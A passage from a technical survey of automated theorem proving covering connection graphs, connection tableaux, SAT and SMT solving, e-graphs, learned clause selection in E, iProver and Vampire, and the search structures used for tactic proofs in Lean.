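Kowalski works through the three example clauses. They start with two links, one from P(a) to "not P(x)" and one from P(f(x)) to "not P(f(f(a)))". Resolving on the first gives P(f(a)) and leaves P(a) without links, so P(a) is deleted. Resolving on the second gives "not P(f(a))", and clause 3 is deleted. The two new clauses inherit a link to each other, and resolving on it gives the empty clause. The first step worked forward from an axiom and the second worked backward from the goal. Because the inherited link connects their results, the prover needs no separate test to detect that the two directions have met.

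The deletions can also settle questions on which plain resolution runs forever, such as whether the earlier clauses "0 is good", "x is not good, or x+1 is good", and "0 is not red" contradict one another. The last clause has no links, so the prover deletes it. In the second clause, "x+1 is good" could only cancel against another copy of the same clause, so it is pure and the prover deletes that clause too. "0 is good" is then pure as well, and deleting it leaves an empty graph, which means that the original clauses do not contradict one another.

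Deleting used links also prevents some repeated work. Eisinger and Ohlbach illustrate this in *Deduction Systems Based on Resolution* with a chain of clauses such as "p or q", "not q or r" and "not r or s". Ordinary resolution can derive "p or s" in two ways, by canceling q first or r first. In a connection graph, canceling q first deletes the link between q and "not q". If the prover later derives "not q or s" from the last two clauses, the "not q" in that clause inherits no link to q, so the prover can't use it to derive "p or s" again.

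The prover may resolve on any link next, but Kowalski prefers links that simplify the graph. The best is a link that is the only one attached to each of the two literals it connects, because the new clause then replaces both parents. If every step would enlarge the graph, the prover should choose one that adds little and produces a short clause, preferably a clause descended from the goal or from a hypothesis of the theorem.

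The links also allow a cheap estimate of how much work remains. Let h_n(L) be the estimated number of steps needed to cancel literal L, looking n levels ahead, with h_0(L) = 1. Then

h_n(L) = 1 + min Σ h_(n−1)(K),

where the minimum runs over the clauses with a link to L, and the sum runs over the other literals K of each such clause. For "not P(f(f(a)))", the only link leads to clause 2, whose other literal has a link to P(a). The estimate is therefore two steps. The true number is three, because the formula ignores whether substitutions fit together. Apart from cases in which two literals merge into one, it never overestimates. The cost of computing it grows only linearly with n, while the number of possible derivations usually grows exponentially.

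### Can a connection graph lose a proof?

Kowalski left the question of completeness to others. It turned out to be hard because a step can remove other possible steps, as Smolka (1982) explains in *Completeness of the Connection Graph Proof Procedure for Unit-Refutable Clause Sets*. In ordinary resolution, a possible step remains possible, but in a connection graph, resolving on one link can make a literal pure and so delete links that the prover has not tried.

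Eisinger and Ohlbach report that if the clauses are contradictory, some sequence of link selections leads to the empty clause. They also report that the procedure is confluent for contradictory clauses, meaning that no step destroys the possibility of a proof, so the prover never has to backtrack. Confluence requires an extra condition on the deletion of tautologies. Under Kowalski's original deletion rule, a refutation exists at the start, but some selections lead to a graph from which no refutation can be reached.

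Even if a confluent prover can always still reach a proof, it could run forever without finding one. Bibel (1981), in *On the Completeness of Connection Graph Resolution*, therefore asked for strong completeness, which means that any sequence of selections finds a refutation as long as each link has a finite chance to be selected. Smolka proved a result of this kind for unit-refutable clause sets, which resolution can refute using only steps in which one parent has a single literal. The set of three example clauses is unit-refutable, as is every contradictory set of clauses with at most one unnegated literal each.

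The expected result does not hold for clause sets in general, because with some contradictory sets a prover can treat all links fairly, in the usual sense, and still never reach the empty clause. Bibel and Elmar Eder published a proof of strong completeness in 1997, but Siekmann and Wrightson reported a counterexample to it in *Erratum* (2001). The title of their *An Open Research Problem* (2002) still described strong completeness as open, presumably because a different notion of fairness might work.

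It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because Kowalski gives no benchmark results. He considered experiments with actual programs "generally inconclusive, when not misleading". Leading saturation provers now use term indexes to find resolution partners quickly, without making the available steps depend on earlier deletions.

### Connection tableaux

The connection method, which Wolfgang Bibel developed, uses the same kind of link but does not derive new clauses. The prover builds one candidate proof and revises it until it works. In the version with clauses, the candidate is a tree called a connection tableau, whose nodes are literals from copies of the input clauses. Rawson, Eisenhofer and Kovács (2026), in *Constraint Learning for Non-Confluent Proof Search*, give three rules for building it:

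- **Start** puts an input clause at the root, usually one from the negated goal. Each of its literals becomes an open branch.
- **Extension** takes an open literal and connects it to a complementary literal in a new copy of an input clause. The other literals of that clause become open branches below it.
- **Reduction** closes a branch by connecting its literal to a complementary one higher up on the same branch.

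A tableau with no open branches is a proof. In the example, the prover starts with "not P(f(f(a)))". It connects this to a copy of clause 2 with x = f(a), which leaves "not P(f(a))" open. Another copy of clause 2, with x = a, leaves "not P(a)" open, and P(a) closes the branch. Each open literal matches only one clause, so the prover has no alternatives to try.

Starting from P(a), a depth-first prover that always tries clause 2 first would follow the endless chain P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on. Connection provers therefore use iterative deepening. They search with a small limit on, say, the length of a branch, and start again with a larger limit if they find no proof. Restarting repeats earlier work, but if each extra level multiplies the work by b, all the searches together take at most b/(b − 1) times as much work as the last one, or twice as much when b is 2.

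A regularity check removes some pointless branches by rejecting any tableau in which the same literal occurs twice on one branch, for example because the prover has reduced p to q and then q back to p. This pruning is safe because the prover can use any proof of the lower p directly for the upper one.

Researchers in Munich developed SETHEO, a fast and elaborate prover of this type, around 1990. leanCoP, by Jens Otten and Bibel, is much simpler. Its core is a few lines of Prolog, a programming language whose built-in search is already depth-first with backtracking. According to Otten and Bibel (2003), it still proved some problems that the leading provers of the time could not. Otten (2023) describes relatives of leanCoP for intuitionistic and modal logic.

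### How much to backtrack

Connection tableaux are not confluent. All branches share one substitution, so closing one branch may make it impossible to close another. Färber (2023), in *A Curiously Effective Backtracking Strategy for Connection Tableaux*, gives this example:

1. P(x) or Q(x)
2. not P(y) or R(y)
3. not P(z)
4. not R(a)
5. not R(b)
6. not Q(c)

The prover starts with clause 1 and must close both P(x) and Q(x). It connects P(x) to clause 2 and the resulting R(y) to clause 4, which makes x equal to a. It can't close Q(a), because only "not Q(c)" is available. With full backtracking, it first tries clause 5 for R(y), which makes x equal to b and fails for the same reason. It then returns to P(x) and connects it to clause 3. This leaves x free, so Q(x) can connect to clause 6.

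In larger problems, a prover may try thousands of ways to close one branch when the cause of the failure is elsewhere. Otten's restricted backtracking discards all alternatives for a literal once the prover has closed the branches below it. In the example, this loses the proof because the prover treats P(x) as solved after the first attempt. Färber's version keeps alternatives that begin with a different step. It skips clause 5, tries clause 3 and finds the proof.

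Neither restriction is complete, but Otten (2010), in *Restricting backtracking in connection calculi*, calls restricted backtracking the most effective pruning technique for connection provers up to that time. Färber tested both versions in meanCoP, a faster relative of leanCoP, with ten seconds per problem. Most of the problems come from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, and Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres:

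| Problem set | Problems | Full backtracking | Otten's restriction | Färber's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 7,492 | 1,731 | 1,988 | 2,126 |
| Mizar, with needed premises only | 2,078 | 546 | 730 | 850 |
| Mizar, with all earlier facts | 2,078 | 208 | 341 | 294 |
| Mizar, with premises minimized by provers | 32,524 | 9,247 | 13,562 | 16,135 |
| Flyspeck | 27,111 | 4,038 | 4,267 | 4,994 |

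The complete search came last on every set. Färber's milder restriction did best on all sets except the one in which each problem includes every earlier fact in the library. The many irrelevant facts in that set probably create too many different first steps to be worth keeping.

Rawson and colleagues' prover hopCoP reduces backtracking without giving up completeness. When it gets stuck, it identifies which parts of the tableau caused the problem and records that they must not occur together. In Färber's example, it could record that Q(x) cannot remain in its place while x equals a. If another way of closing P(x) also makes x equal to a, hopCoP rejects it immediately.

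On one TPTP puzzle, meanCoP with full backtracking needed 6,445,008 extension steps to establish that there was no proof at depth seven. hopCoP needed 48,517, although it had needed more steps than meanCoP at depths three to six. hopCoP takes longer per step, but it still solved more problems in ten seconds:

| Problem set | meanCoP, full backtracking | meanCoP, with cuts | hopCoP |
|---|---|---|---|
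| TPTP | 3,578 | 3,283 | 4,026 |
| Mizar, with needed premises only | 480 | 562 | 589 |
| Mizar, with all earlier facts | 157 | 337 | 203 |
| Mizar, with premises minimized by provers | 7,592 | 9,748 | 13,040 |

Rawson and colleagues used different settings and a different version of TPTP from Färber, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. They also warn against ranking the two programs by these results, since the programs differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that much of the benefit of incomplete backtracking comes from avoiding repeated failures, which a complete prover can also do. The large set of irrelevant facts is again an exception.

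Connection provers are no longer the strongest provers for first-order logic in general, but Rawson and colleagues consider them competitive on problems with many irrelevant axioms. Their simplicity also makes them popular for experiments with learned guidance, which the next section covers.

### Conflicts in a SAT solver

hopCoP borrows its main idea from SAT solvers, where learning from dead ends has been standard since the late 1990s. To find values that make all its clauses true, a SAT solver alternates between two activities. It makes a decision, which is a guess that some symbol is true or false, and then it propagates. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the remaining one has to be true.

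The implication graph records these consequences. Its nodes are the literals that the solver currently treats as true, and arrows lead to each forced literal from the literals that forced it. Decisions have no incoming arrows. Consider these clauses:

1. not p or q
2. not r or s
3. not q or not s or t
4. not s or not t

Suppose the solver first decides that p is true, and clause 1 forces q. It then decides that an unrelated symbol u is true, which forces nothing. Next it decides that r is true. Clause 2 forces s, and clause 3 forces t because q and s are both true. Clause 4 is now false.

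To find the cause, the solver follows the arrows back from the conflict. It resolves clause 4 with clause 3, which had forced t, and gets "not q or not s". It can stop there, because s is the only symbol in this clause whose value depends on the latest decision. The solver adds "not q or not s" to its clauses and jumps back to the point just after it derived q. This also undoes the decision about u, which had nothing to do with the conflict. The new clause forces s to be false, and clause 2 then forces r to be false.

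The learned clause prunes the search by excluding 2^(n−2) of the 2^n possible assignments, where n is the number of symbols in the problem. These include many that the solver would have reached through different decisions. A clause that only ruled out the combination of decisions, "not p or not r", would be weaker, since q and s can also become true for other reasons.

This pruning is safe because every learned clause follows from the original ones by resolution. hopCoP's learned constraints, by contrast, describe dead ends in its search and don't show whether the axioms are contradictory. They also hold only for one depth limit, so hopCoP has to start afresh at the next. A SAT solver can keep its learned clauses for the whole run, though it usually deletes the less useful ones to save memory and at worst has to derive them again.

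If a conflict occurs when no decisions are left to undo, the clauses are contradictory. If every symbol has a value and there is no conflict, the solver has found a solution. There are only finitely many assignments, so the search is complete and always ends, given enough time and memory.

Many solvers choose the next decision using activity scores, which the solver Chaff introduced in 2001. A symbol's score rises when the symbol takes part in a conflict, and all scores fade with time. The solver picks the undecided symbol with the highest score, so it concentrates on the part of the problem that has recently produced conflicts. It also restarts from time to time, dropping all its decisions but keeping the scores and learned clauses.

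Since each learned clause follows from earlier ones, a list of them serves as a proof that another program can check. Such proofs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that if each whole number from 1 to 7,825 is colored red or blue, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² have the same color. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

SMT solvers, such as Z3 and cvc5, extend this method to statements about numbers, functions and other objects. The SAT solver treats each basic statement, such as x < y, as a symbol that is true or false. A separate program for each theory, such as arithmetic, checks whether these choices are compatible. If the SAT solver assumes x < y, y < z and z < x, the arithmetic program reports that at least one must be false. The SAT solver adds this as a new clause and continues as it would after any other conflict.

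### Merging equal terms in an e-graph

SMT solvers commonly use an e-graph to check statements about equality. Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen developed the method around 1980. Each node is a function symbol, and its arrows lead to its arguments, which are classes of terms that the solver has recorded as equal. When the solver adds a new equality, it merges the classes of the two terms. If s and t are in the same class, f(s) and f(t) must also be equal, so the solver merges their classes too. This rule is called congruence, and applying it until nothing changes is called congruence closure.

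Suppose that applying f to a three times gives a, and that applying it five times also gives a. Write f³(a) for f(f(f(a))), and so on. Congruence closure shows that f(a) = a:

1. The prover merges f³(a) with a. By congruence, f⁴(a) joins f(a), and f⁵(a) joins f²(a).
2. It merges f⁵(a) with a. Since f⁵(a) is already in a class with f²(a), this makes f²(a) equal to a.
3. By congruence, f³(a) is equal to f(a). But f³(a) is also equal to a, so f(a) equals a.

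The order of the merges affects only the running time. Each merge reduces the number of classes, so the process must end. A good implementation takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n nodes.

When a fact contains variables, the solver has to choose which instances to add. It usually uses e-matching, which searches the e-graph for terms that fit a given pattern. In the chain example, the outcome depends on the pattern for clause 2. With the pattern P(f(x)), the term P(f(f(a))) in clause 3 gives x = f(a). The new instance contains P(f(a)), which gives x = a. After that nothing else matches, and propagation alone finds the contradiction. With the pattern P(x), the solver also finds the instances it needs, but each instance produces a larger term that matches again, so the matching could continue forever. Literal selection made the same difference in a saturation prover.

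E-matching is incomplete because a pattern may miss an instance that the proof needs. Solvers also limit the number of rounds or instances. When an SMT solver stops without a proof on a problem with variables, it therefore often returns "unknown".

### Equality saturation and grind

Equality saturation, which Ross Tate and colleagues introduced for compilers in 2009, uses an e-graph to try many rewrite rules at once. An ordinary rewriter replaces a term and loses the old version. For example, a rule that replaces multiplication by two with addition might turn (a × 2)/2 into (a + a)/2. A rule that regroups (x × y)/z as x × (y/z) can then no longer apply, so the rewriter may never reduce the expression to a. Equality saturation adds a + a to the class of terms equal to a × 2 and keeps both. The regrouping rule still applies and gives a × (2/2), which simplifies to a × 1 and then to a.

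Sharing keeps the graph small. If an expression has 20 separate parts and each has two equal forms, about 20 extra nodes represent all 2^20 (about a million) versions. The process stops when no rule adds anything new or when it reaches a limit on time or size.

Extraction then picks the best version. The program gives every node a weight, adds the lowest weights of its arguments, and keeps the node with the lowest total in each class. This method counts a subterm each time it occurs. If a shared subterm should count only once, finding the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A prover can often skip extraction. To prove two terms equal, it only has to check whether they are in the same class, and then collect the merges that connect them as a proof.

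Some rules still make the graph very large. If the rules let addition be reordered and regrouped freely, the graph for a sum of n different terms needs a separate class for every non-empty subset of those terms. Ten terms give 1,023 classes with more than 57,000 nodes. Provers therefore often handle such laws with special procedures that put sums into a standard form.

Lean's grind tactic, which became available to users in 2025, combines several of these methods. It assumes the negation of the goal and looks for a contradiction. An e-graph holds the known terms and equalities. E-matching uses suitable patterns to add instances of library theorems marked for this purpose. Separate procedures for linear arithmetic and algebraic equations read facts from the e-graph and add new ones. When these steps produce no new facts, grind splits the problem into cases.

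Lean's grind tactic turns a successful search into an ordinary Lean proof, which the kernel checks. Limits on case splits, matching rounds and instances keep the search short. Lean's developers advise against using grind for large combinatorial puzzles and recommend bv_decide instead, a tactic that calls a SAT solver. For a program that searches for tactic proofs, a call to grind is a single step, even if that call involves hundreds of merges.

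| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Next move | What the prover discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection graph | Literals, grouped into clauses | Possible resolution steps | Link that most simplifies the graph | Used links, tautologies, clauses with a pure literal |
| Connection tableau | Literals in copies of input clauses | Branches and connections | Depth-first, with a rising limit | Repeated literals on a branch; with restricted backtracking, alternatives for solved literals (unsafe) |
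| Implication graph | Literals currently true | From causes to forced literals | Propagation, then the most active symbol | Assignments that violate a learned clause |
| E-graph | Function symbols, grouped into classes of equal terms | From a function to its arguments' classes | All merges, then pattern matches | Duplicate terms; instances beyond the limits (unsafe) |

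## Learned guidance inside classical provers

Saturation provers must choose the next clause, connection provers the next tableau step, and some provers that use a SAT solver the next instance. A model trained on earlier searches can replace the hand-written heuristic that makes these choices or work alongside it. The inference rules stay the same, so even a bad model cannot lead to an invalid proof. A model can make the search incomplete if it keeps postponing a clause that every proof needs, but using an age queue alongside the model prevents this.

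### Learning from clauses that ended up in proofs

ENIGMA, which Jan Jakubův and Josef Urban introduced in 2017, guides clause selection in E. Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues (2019), in *ENIGMA-NG*, describe how it works:

1. E runs on many problems with one of its usual strategies.
2. When it finds a proof, it labels every clause it selected. Clauses that are part of the proof are positive examples, and all others are negative.
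3. A learning program trains a classifier on these examples.
4. E runs again and gives weight 1 to clauses that the classifier considers useful and weight 10 to the rest. Lighter clauses come first. Any new proofs provide more training data.

Given the earlier clauses P(a), "not P(x) or P(f(x))" and "not P(f(f(a)))", E might reason forward and select P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and P(f(f(f(a)))) before the third input clause. P(f(a)) and P(f(f(a))) would then be positive examples, and P(f(f(f(a)))) would be negative. These labels are only approximate, since a negative clause might have led to a different proof.

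The classifier takes numbers as input, so ENIGMA counts features of each clause, such as its literals, symbols and short paths through its terms. For example, P(f(a,b)) contains the paths (P, f, a) and (P, f, b). ENIGMA adds the same counts for the goal, so a clause can get different scores in different problems. The original version, in *ENIGMA* (2017), used a very fast classifier so that scoring would hardly slow E down. Later versions used boosted trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the counts and outputs a number, and the sum of these numbers determines the probability that the clause is useful. According to *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (2019), trees were still ENIGMA's strongest setting, although it could already use neural networks.

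The model can select every clause, or it can select about half while E's ordinary queues select the rest. Combining them usually works better, because the older heuristics help where the model has overfitted its training examples. The model also needs to run with the strategy that produced its training data, because with a different term ordering E may rewrite the same terms into forms absent from that data.

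These versions score a clause using only its own features and those of the goal. But a clause may be useful only when there is another to combine with it. *Learning Theorem Proving Components* (Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of ENIGMA that scores clauses in the context of those already selected. TRAIL, the system in *Learning to Guide a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2021), also represents the prover's state, including the processed clauses and the available actions. It chooses an action using attention, which weighs each action against the processed clauses.

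*MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) reports that ENIGMA and related methods proved about 75% of the Mizar library's problems when given only the premises used in the human proof, and about 60% when given all earlier facts.

### Graphs that leave out the names

A path such as (P, f, a) is useless in a problem where the same things are named Q, g and b. Names often differ because provers generate new ones when they convert formulas to clauses, and libraries keep gaining new definitions.

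Formula graphs avoid the problem. *Guiding an Instantiation Prover with Graph Neural Networks* (Chvalovský, Korovin and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with a node for each clause, term and symbol. Edges connect clauses to their literals, with a mark for negation, and terms to their symbols and arguments. The graph omits the symbols' names, so the clauses about P and f give the same graph as the clauses about good numbers, and the model must score them the same way.

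A graph neural network starts by giving each node a vector, or list of numbers, that depends only on the node's type, such as "variable" or "clause from the goal". In each round, every node receives messages from its neighbors and updates its vector. After ten rounds, the vector reflects the structure up to ten edges away, so the network can recognize a symbol by its role. For example, the axiom "if x < y and y < z, then x < z" has the same shape whatever the relation is called.

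*Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) introduced the network design and used it to guide the connection prover leanCoP. ENIGMA later adopted the design.

### Choosing instances in iProver

iProver, by Konstantin Korovin, can prove theorems by adding instances of clauses until a SAT solver finds a contradiction. On the three example clauses, it might proceed like this:

1. It replaces every variable with one constant, say c, and passes the result to the SAT solver: P(a), "not P(c) or P(f(c))" and "not P(f(f(a)))".
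2. The solver finds a solution in which P(c) is false. This stands for "not P(x)", which conflicts with P(a) when x = a. iProver adds the instance "not P(a) or P(f(a))".
3. Now P(f(a)) must be true, which conflicts with "not P(x)" when x = f(a). iProver adds "not P(f(a)) or P(f(f(a)))".
4. The solver finds no solution, so the original clauses contradict one another.

Larger problems produce a great many instances, and a proof usually needs only a few of them. Chvalovský, Korovin and colleagues let a graph network choose which clauses to use next. They gave iProver 15 seconds for each of 2,896 Mizar problems that it had not trained on:

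| Setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Usual queues | 500 |
| Usual queues, but iProver also exchanges data with the network's server | 475 |
| The same, and the server computes scores that iProver ignores | 455 |
| iProver follows the scores | 1,093 |

The two middle rows separate the effect of the model's delay from the effect of its choices. The delay alone reduced the number of problems solved from 500 to 455, and the model's better choices then multiplied that number by 2.4. The machine had eight graphics processors, which the usual queues do not need, so the gain per dollar is smaller than the gain per second.

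The choice of training examples mattered almost as much as the network. iProver solved 689 problems with a network trained by ENIGMA's method, which uses only the selected clauses, and 1,017 with a network of the same size trained on samples of the clause sets scored during real searches. Those sets also contain clauses that iProver never selected, so they are closer to the network's input in use.

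The network ignores names, which helped when iProver was tested on 13,370 theorems from newer Mizar articles, more than half of which use new terminology. iProver solved 3,657 of the theorems with the network and 1,662 without it.

### When a slow model is worth its delay

A model can reduce the number of selections a proof needs and still make the prover slower. Schulz and Möhrmann report 30 million passive clauses after 300 seconds, which means that E produces about 100,000 clauses a second. A model that takes a millisecond per clause would need 100 seconds to score the clauses E produces in one second.

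The number of clauses a prover generates grows roughly with the square of the number of selections, so a prover that needs q times fewer selections generates about q² times fewer clauses. A model that makes each clause take c times as long to process therefore breaks even at about q = √c. If c is 100, the prover has to find its proofs with a tenth of the usual selections, not a hundredth, to break even. This rough estimate shows why a model can be worth using if it is moderately slow but not if it is very slow.

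Developers have found several ways to lower the cost:

- **Run the model once.** Bártek and Suda's network sets the symbol weights before the search, so Vampire then runs at its normal speed.
- **Read less.** Suda (2021), in *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer*, scores a clause only by its derivation history. Vampire stores a vector for each clause and computes a new one from the vectors of the parents, without looking at what the clause says. With a similar network, Suda (2021), in *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History*, improved Vampire's results by 41% on a relevant subset of SMT-LIB, a large collection of problems for SMT solvers.
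- **Filter first.** Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance*, use a fast model to reject clauses before a slow one sees them. They also run the neural model on a shared server with graphics processors.
- **Score in batches.** iProver sends about 1,000 clauses at a time.

The gains that Bártek and Suda reported for learned symbol weights do not include the time spent running the network. In their prototype, running it on a single problem took roughly 16 seconds, about as long as the time limit for the whole search. The weights are therefore useful for large batches of problems, which share much of this time, but not yet for one problem with a short limit. Vampire solved 1,453 problems both with learned weights and with uniform weights. It needed fewer selections with the learned weights on 828 of them and more on 471.

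Symbol weights are also easier to interpret than the scores of most networks. The network usually gave low weights to symbols in the goal, so it had learned goal direction, a known heuristic, from examples. In one problem it gave high weights to the names that Vampire had introduced for parts of formulas, and Vampire found a proof in a quarter of a second. Bártek and Suda had to keep all weights above 1 because, with negative weights, a clause could become lighter as it grew, and Vampire would follow endless chains of longer and longer clauses.

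### Neural clause selection in Vampire

The newest system for Vampire, which Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, introduced, combines several of these ideas:

1. A graph network reads the input clauses once and computes a vector for each clause and symbol.
2. For each derived clause, a small network combines the vectors of its parents with the inference rule that produced it.
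3. Another small network builds vectors for terms from those of their parts. Vampire stores each distinct term only once, so it can reuse these vectors.
4. A last network turns both kinds of vectors, along with simple features such as age and weight, into a score. A single queue sorted by this score replaces the usual ones.

Vampire trains the networks on its own successful searches. It trains them to score the clauses that ended up in the proof better than all the others waiting at each selection. In Suda's experiment on TPTP, Vampire solved 20% more test problems with these networks than with its baseline strategy.

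Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, repeated the training on four collections, with a limit of about 12 seconds per problem. All but the TPTP problems were new to the model:

| Source of problems | Problems | Default strategy | With learned guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
| Rocq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |
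| TPTP (training problems) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 28% |

These gains did not carry over between collections. After full training, each model did worse than Vampire's default strategy on the other collections, except for the TPTP model on Mizar problems. That advantage disappeared when the training set excluded TPTP's 1,840 Mizar problems. On one TPTP problem, the TPTP model led to a proof in about 160 clause selections, while the Rocq model would have put one of the necessary clauses about 8,000 places down the queue.

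So leaving out names helps with new terminology within a library, but not with a different library. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban suspect that the models mostly adapt to how each collection's statements are translated into first-order logic. Mizar's export, for example, expresses types as extra conditions, while Isabelle's attaches tags to terms, so their graphs differ. A single model trained on all four collections for 17 days reached 95% to 101% of the specialized models' results. This suggests that the networks were large enough and lacked only varied training data.

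Learned selection can also make up for missing restrictions in the calculus. Without the term ordering, Vampire solved 40.4% of the TPTP problems. A trained model raised this to 61.3%, above the 55.3% that the default strategy solved without a model. But the default strategy with its own model solved 70.3%, so the ordering still helps.

The benefit shrinks when Vampire runs many strategies. Models improved five complementary strategies by 24% on average, but together the five solved only 13.9% more problems, probably partly because some strategies differ in how they select clauses and a model overrides those differences. The only one of the five that used SInE still added 338 problems after training, so learned clause selection does not replace premise selection.

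After a 20-day search for further strategies, a schedule that could also use guided strategies covered 4.1% more problems than one without them. At a limit of about 12 seconds, closer to what a proof assistant user would accept, it solved 76.1% of the problems, compared with 67.8% without guided strategies. The models had trained on these TPTP problems, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

### Guiding connection provers

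monteCoP, rlCoP and plCoP replace leanCoP's depth-first search with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising or little-visited sequences of steps and records their results. *Monte Carlo Tableau Proof Search* (2016) reports that monteCoP proved 17.9% new problems on one dataset compared with a conventional connection prover.

rlCoP, from *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), learns both a policy, which gives each possible step a probability, and a value function, which estimates how promising a tableau is. Before it has learned a value function, it uses 0.95^g for a tableau with g open goals. This gives about 0.90 for two open goals and 0.36 for twenty. The formula assumes that the goals are independent, which is often wrong. In Färber's example, one way of closing P(x) made it impossible to close Q(x). A learned value function could in principle notice such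 conflicts.

rlCoP and its successor plCoP alternate between proving and learning. According to *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020), plCoP builds a search tree for each training problem and extracts examples for both models from tableaux in the tree.

A slow model is less of a problem in a search that can return to earlier tableaux, because advice that arrives late may still be useful. A saturation prover needs a score before it selects its next clause. lazyCoP, a connection prover by Michael Rawson and Giles Reger with special rules for equality, takes advantage of this difference by evaluating its policy network while the search continues.

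### Why the model is rarely an LLM

Attempts to use an LLM for each of these decisions are hard to find, and the obvious reason is speed. Vampire's networks have about 250,000 parameters in total. Even a small LLM with a billion parameters has 4,000 times as many, and it typically uses all of them for every word or part of a word it reads. If it took a tenth of a second per clause, it would need almost three hours to score the clauses E produces in one second. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban mention transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, only as a direction for future work. Chvalovský, Korovin and colleagues point out that slow models are better suited to tasks that come up rarely in a single problem, such as premise selection, choosing tactics and suggesting conjectures.

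Using knowledge about language only once, before the search, takes less computation. Schon's *Using the Meaning of Symbol Names to Guide First-Order Logic Reasoning* does this with word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. If the goal is to show that all hammocks are beds, a symbol named "furniture" should matter more than one named "weapon", but formula graphs leave out the meanings of names. Schon gives a lower weight in E to the ten symbols closest in meaning to the goal.

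These weights made E's search more direct on 500 commonsense problems, reducing the average number of processed clauses from 1,104 to 473, but E found nearly the same number of proofs, around 200. SInE had selected the axioms beforehand and may have removed necessary ones from many of the unsolved problems, in which case no clause selection could have solved them.

An LLM could also write a heuristic's code in advance, and the prover would run it at normal speed. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) tries this in planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Most of the generated heuristics compiled at the first attempt or after one repair. One of the best was FF, an established planning heuristic that the LLMs had evidently memorized, since they had not been given it as a reference. Success with this method therefore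 need not mean that an LLM has found a new idea.

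## Trees, graphs and hypergraphs of tactic proofs

In a proof assistant, a search program applies tactics to open goals and has to record which tactics it has tried, which goals they left open, and which goals it must solve together. The few common ways to store this information work the same whether a fixed rule or a language model proposes the tactics. The choice of storage method mainly affects how often the program repeats work.

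### One search in four structures

Suppose a prover has split "G and H" into the goals G and H. Three tactics apply to G, and each turns it into one new goal: G1, G2 or G3. Three tactics also apply to H and turn it into H1, H2 or H3.

The simplest structure is a tree in which each node is a whole proof state, with all its open goals. Suppose the root is {G, H} and the prover can change each goal in three ways. Changing one goal gives six states, and each of these leads to three states in which both goals have changed. The tree therefore has 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 nodes, but only 16 different states, because states such as {G1, H1} occur twice, once for each order in which the prover can change the goals.

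Lean's tactics usually act on the first goal in the list, so a prover can avoid these duplicates by finishing G before it starts on H. But it may find a long proof of G, fail to prove H, and then search for other proofs of G, which cannot help. Connection provers with full backtracking waste time in the same way.

An AND/OR tree gives each goal its own node. The tactic that split "G and H" is an AND node with G and H below it, and each goal is an OR node with its possible tactics below it. The prover now stores only eight goals: G, H and the six that follow from them. It can work on them in any order or on several computers at once. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) presents a tool that builds such trees for Lean. The paper adds that learned provers also benefit, because a model given one goal at a time has a shorter input and an easier choice to make.

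The savings grow quickly with depth. If every goal keeps branching three ways for five steps, G and H each give rise to 364 goals, counting themselves. A search that treats them separately has 728 goals to explore, while one that treats them jointly has 364², or 132,496, different states.

A hypergraph stores the same information as an AND/OR tree but represents each tactic as a hyperedge instead of a node. A hyperedge leads from one goal to a set of subgoals, which is empty if the tactic closes the goal. *HOList* (2019) used this structure for the proof assistant HOL Light, and *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) later combined it with a learned search.

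A prover can merge equal nodes in any of these structures. If G1 and H2 are the same goal, the prover stores seven goals instead of eight and needs to prove that goal only once. It can also merge whole states. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) treats all finished states as one node, so every path to that node proves the state where the path starts.

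| Structure | A node is | A tactic is | Size of the example after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of proof states | All open goals | An edge | 25 states |
| The same, with equal states merged | All open goals | An edge | 16 states |
| AND/OR tree | A goal or a tactic | A node | 8 goals, 6 tactics |
| Hypergraph | A goal | An edge to a set of goals | 8 goals, 6 edges |
| The same, if G1 and H2 are equal | A goal | An edge to a set of goals | 7 goals, 6 edges |

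### Aesop's search with hand-written rules

Lean's Aesop tactic searches an AND/OR tree without a language model. Limperg and From (2023) designed it for proofs that are obvious to people but tedious to write. Users register rules, which can be any tactics, and estimate how likely each is to lead to a proof.

Aesop gives the original goal a priority of 100%. When it applies a rule, each new subgoal gets the priority of its parent multiplied by the rule's success probability. Aesop always works on the goal with the highest priority and tries its most promising rule first. For example, if the original goal is "P or Q", Aesop has two rules with a success probability of 50% each, one that leaves P to prove and one that leaves Q. If a rule with a success probability of 75% then turns P into P′, the new goal has a priority of 37.5%, so Aesop tries Q before it continues with P′. Aesop's documentation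 page *Aesop.Options.Public* lists depth-first and breadth-first search as alternatives to this strategy.

Aesop marks a goal as stuck when no rule is left to try and every rule already applied has a stuck subgoal. It also stops working on anything that can no longer affect the result, such as Q once it has proved P.

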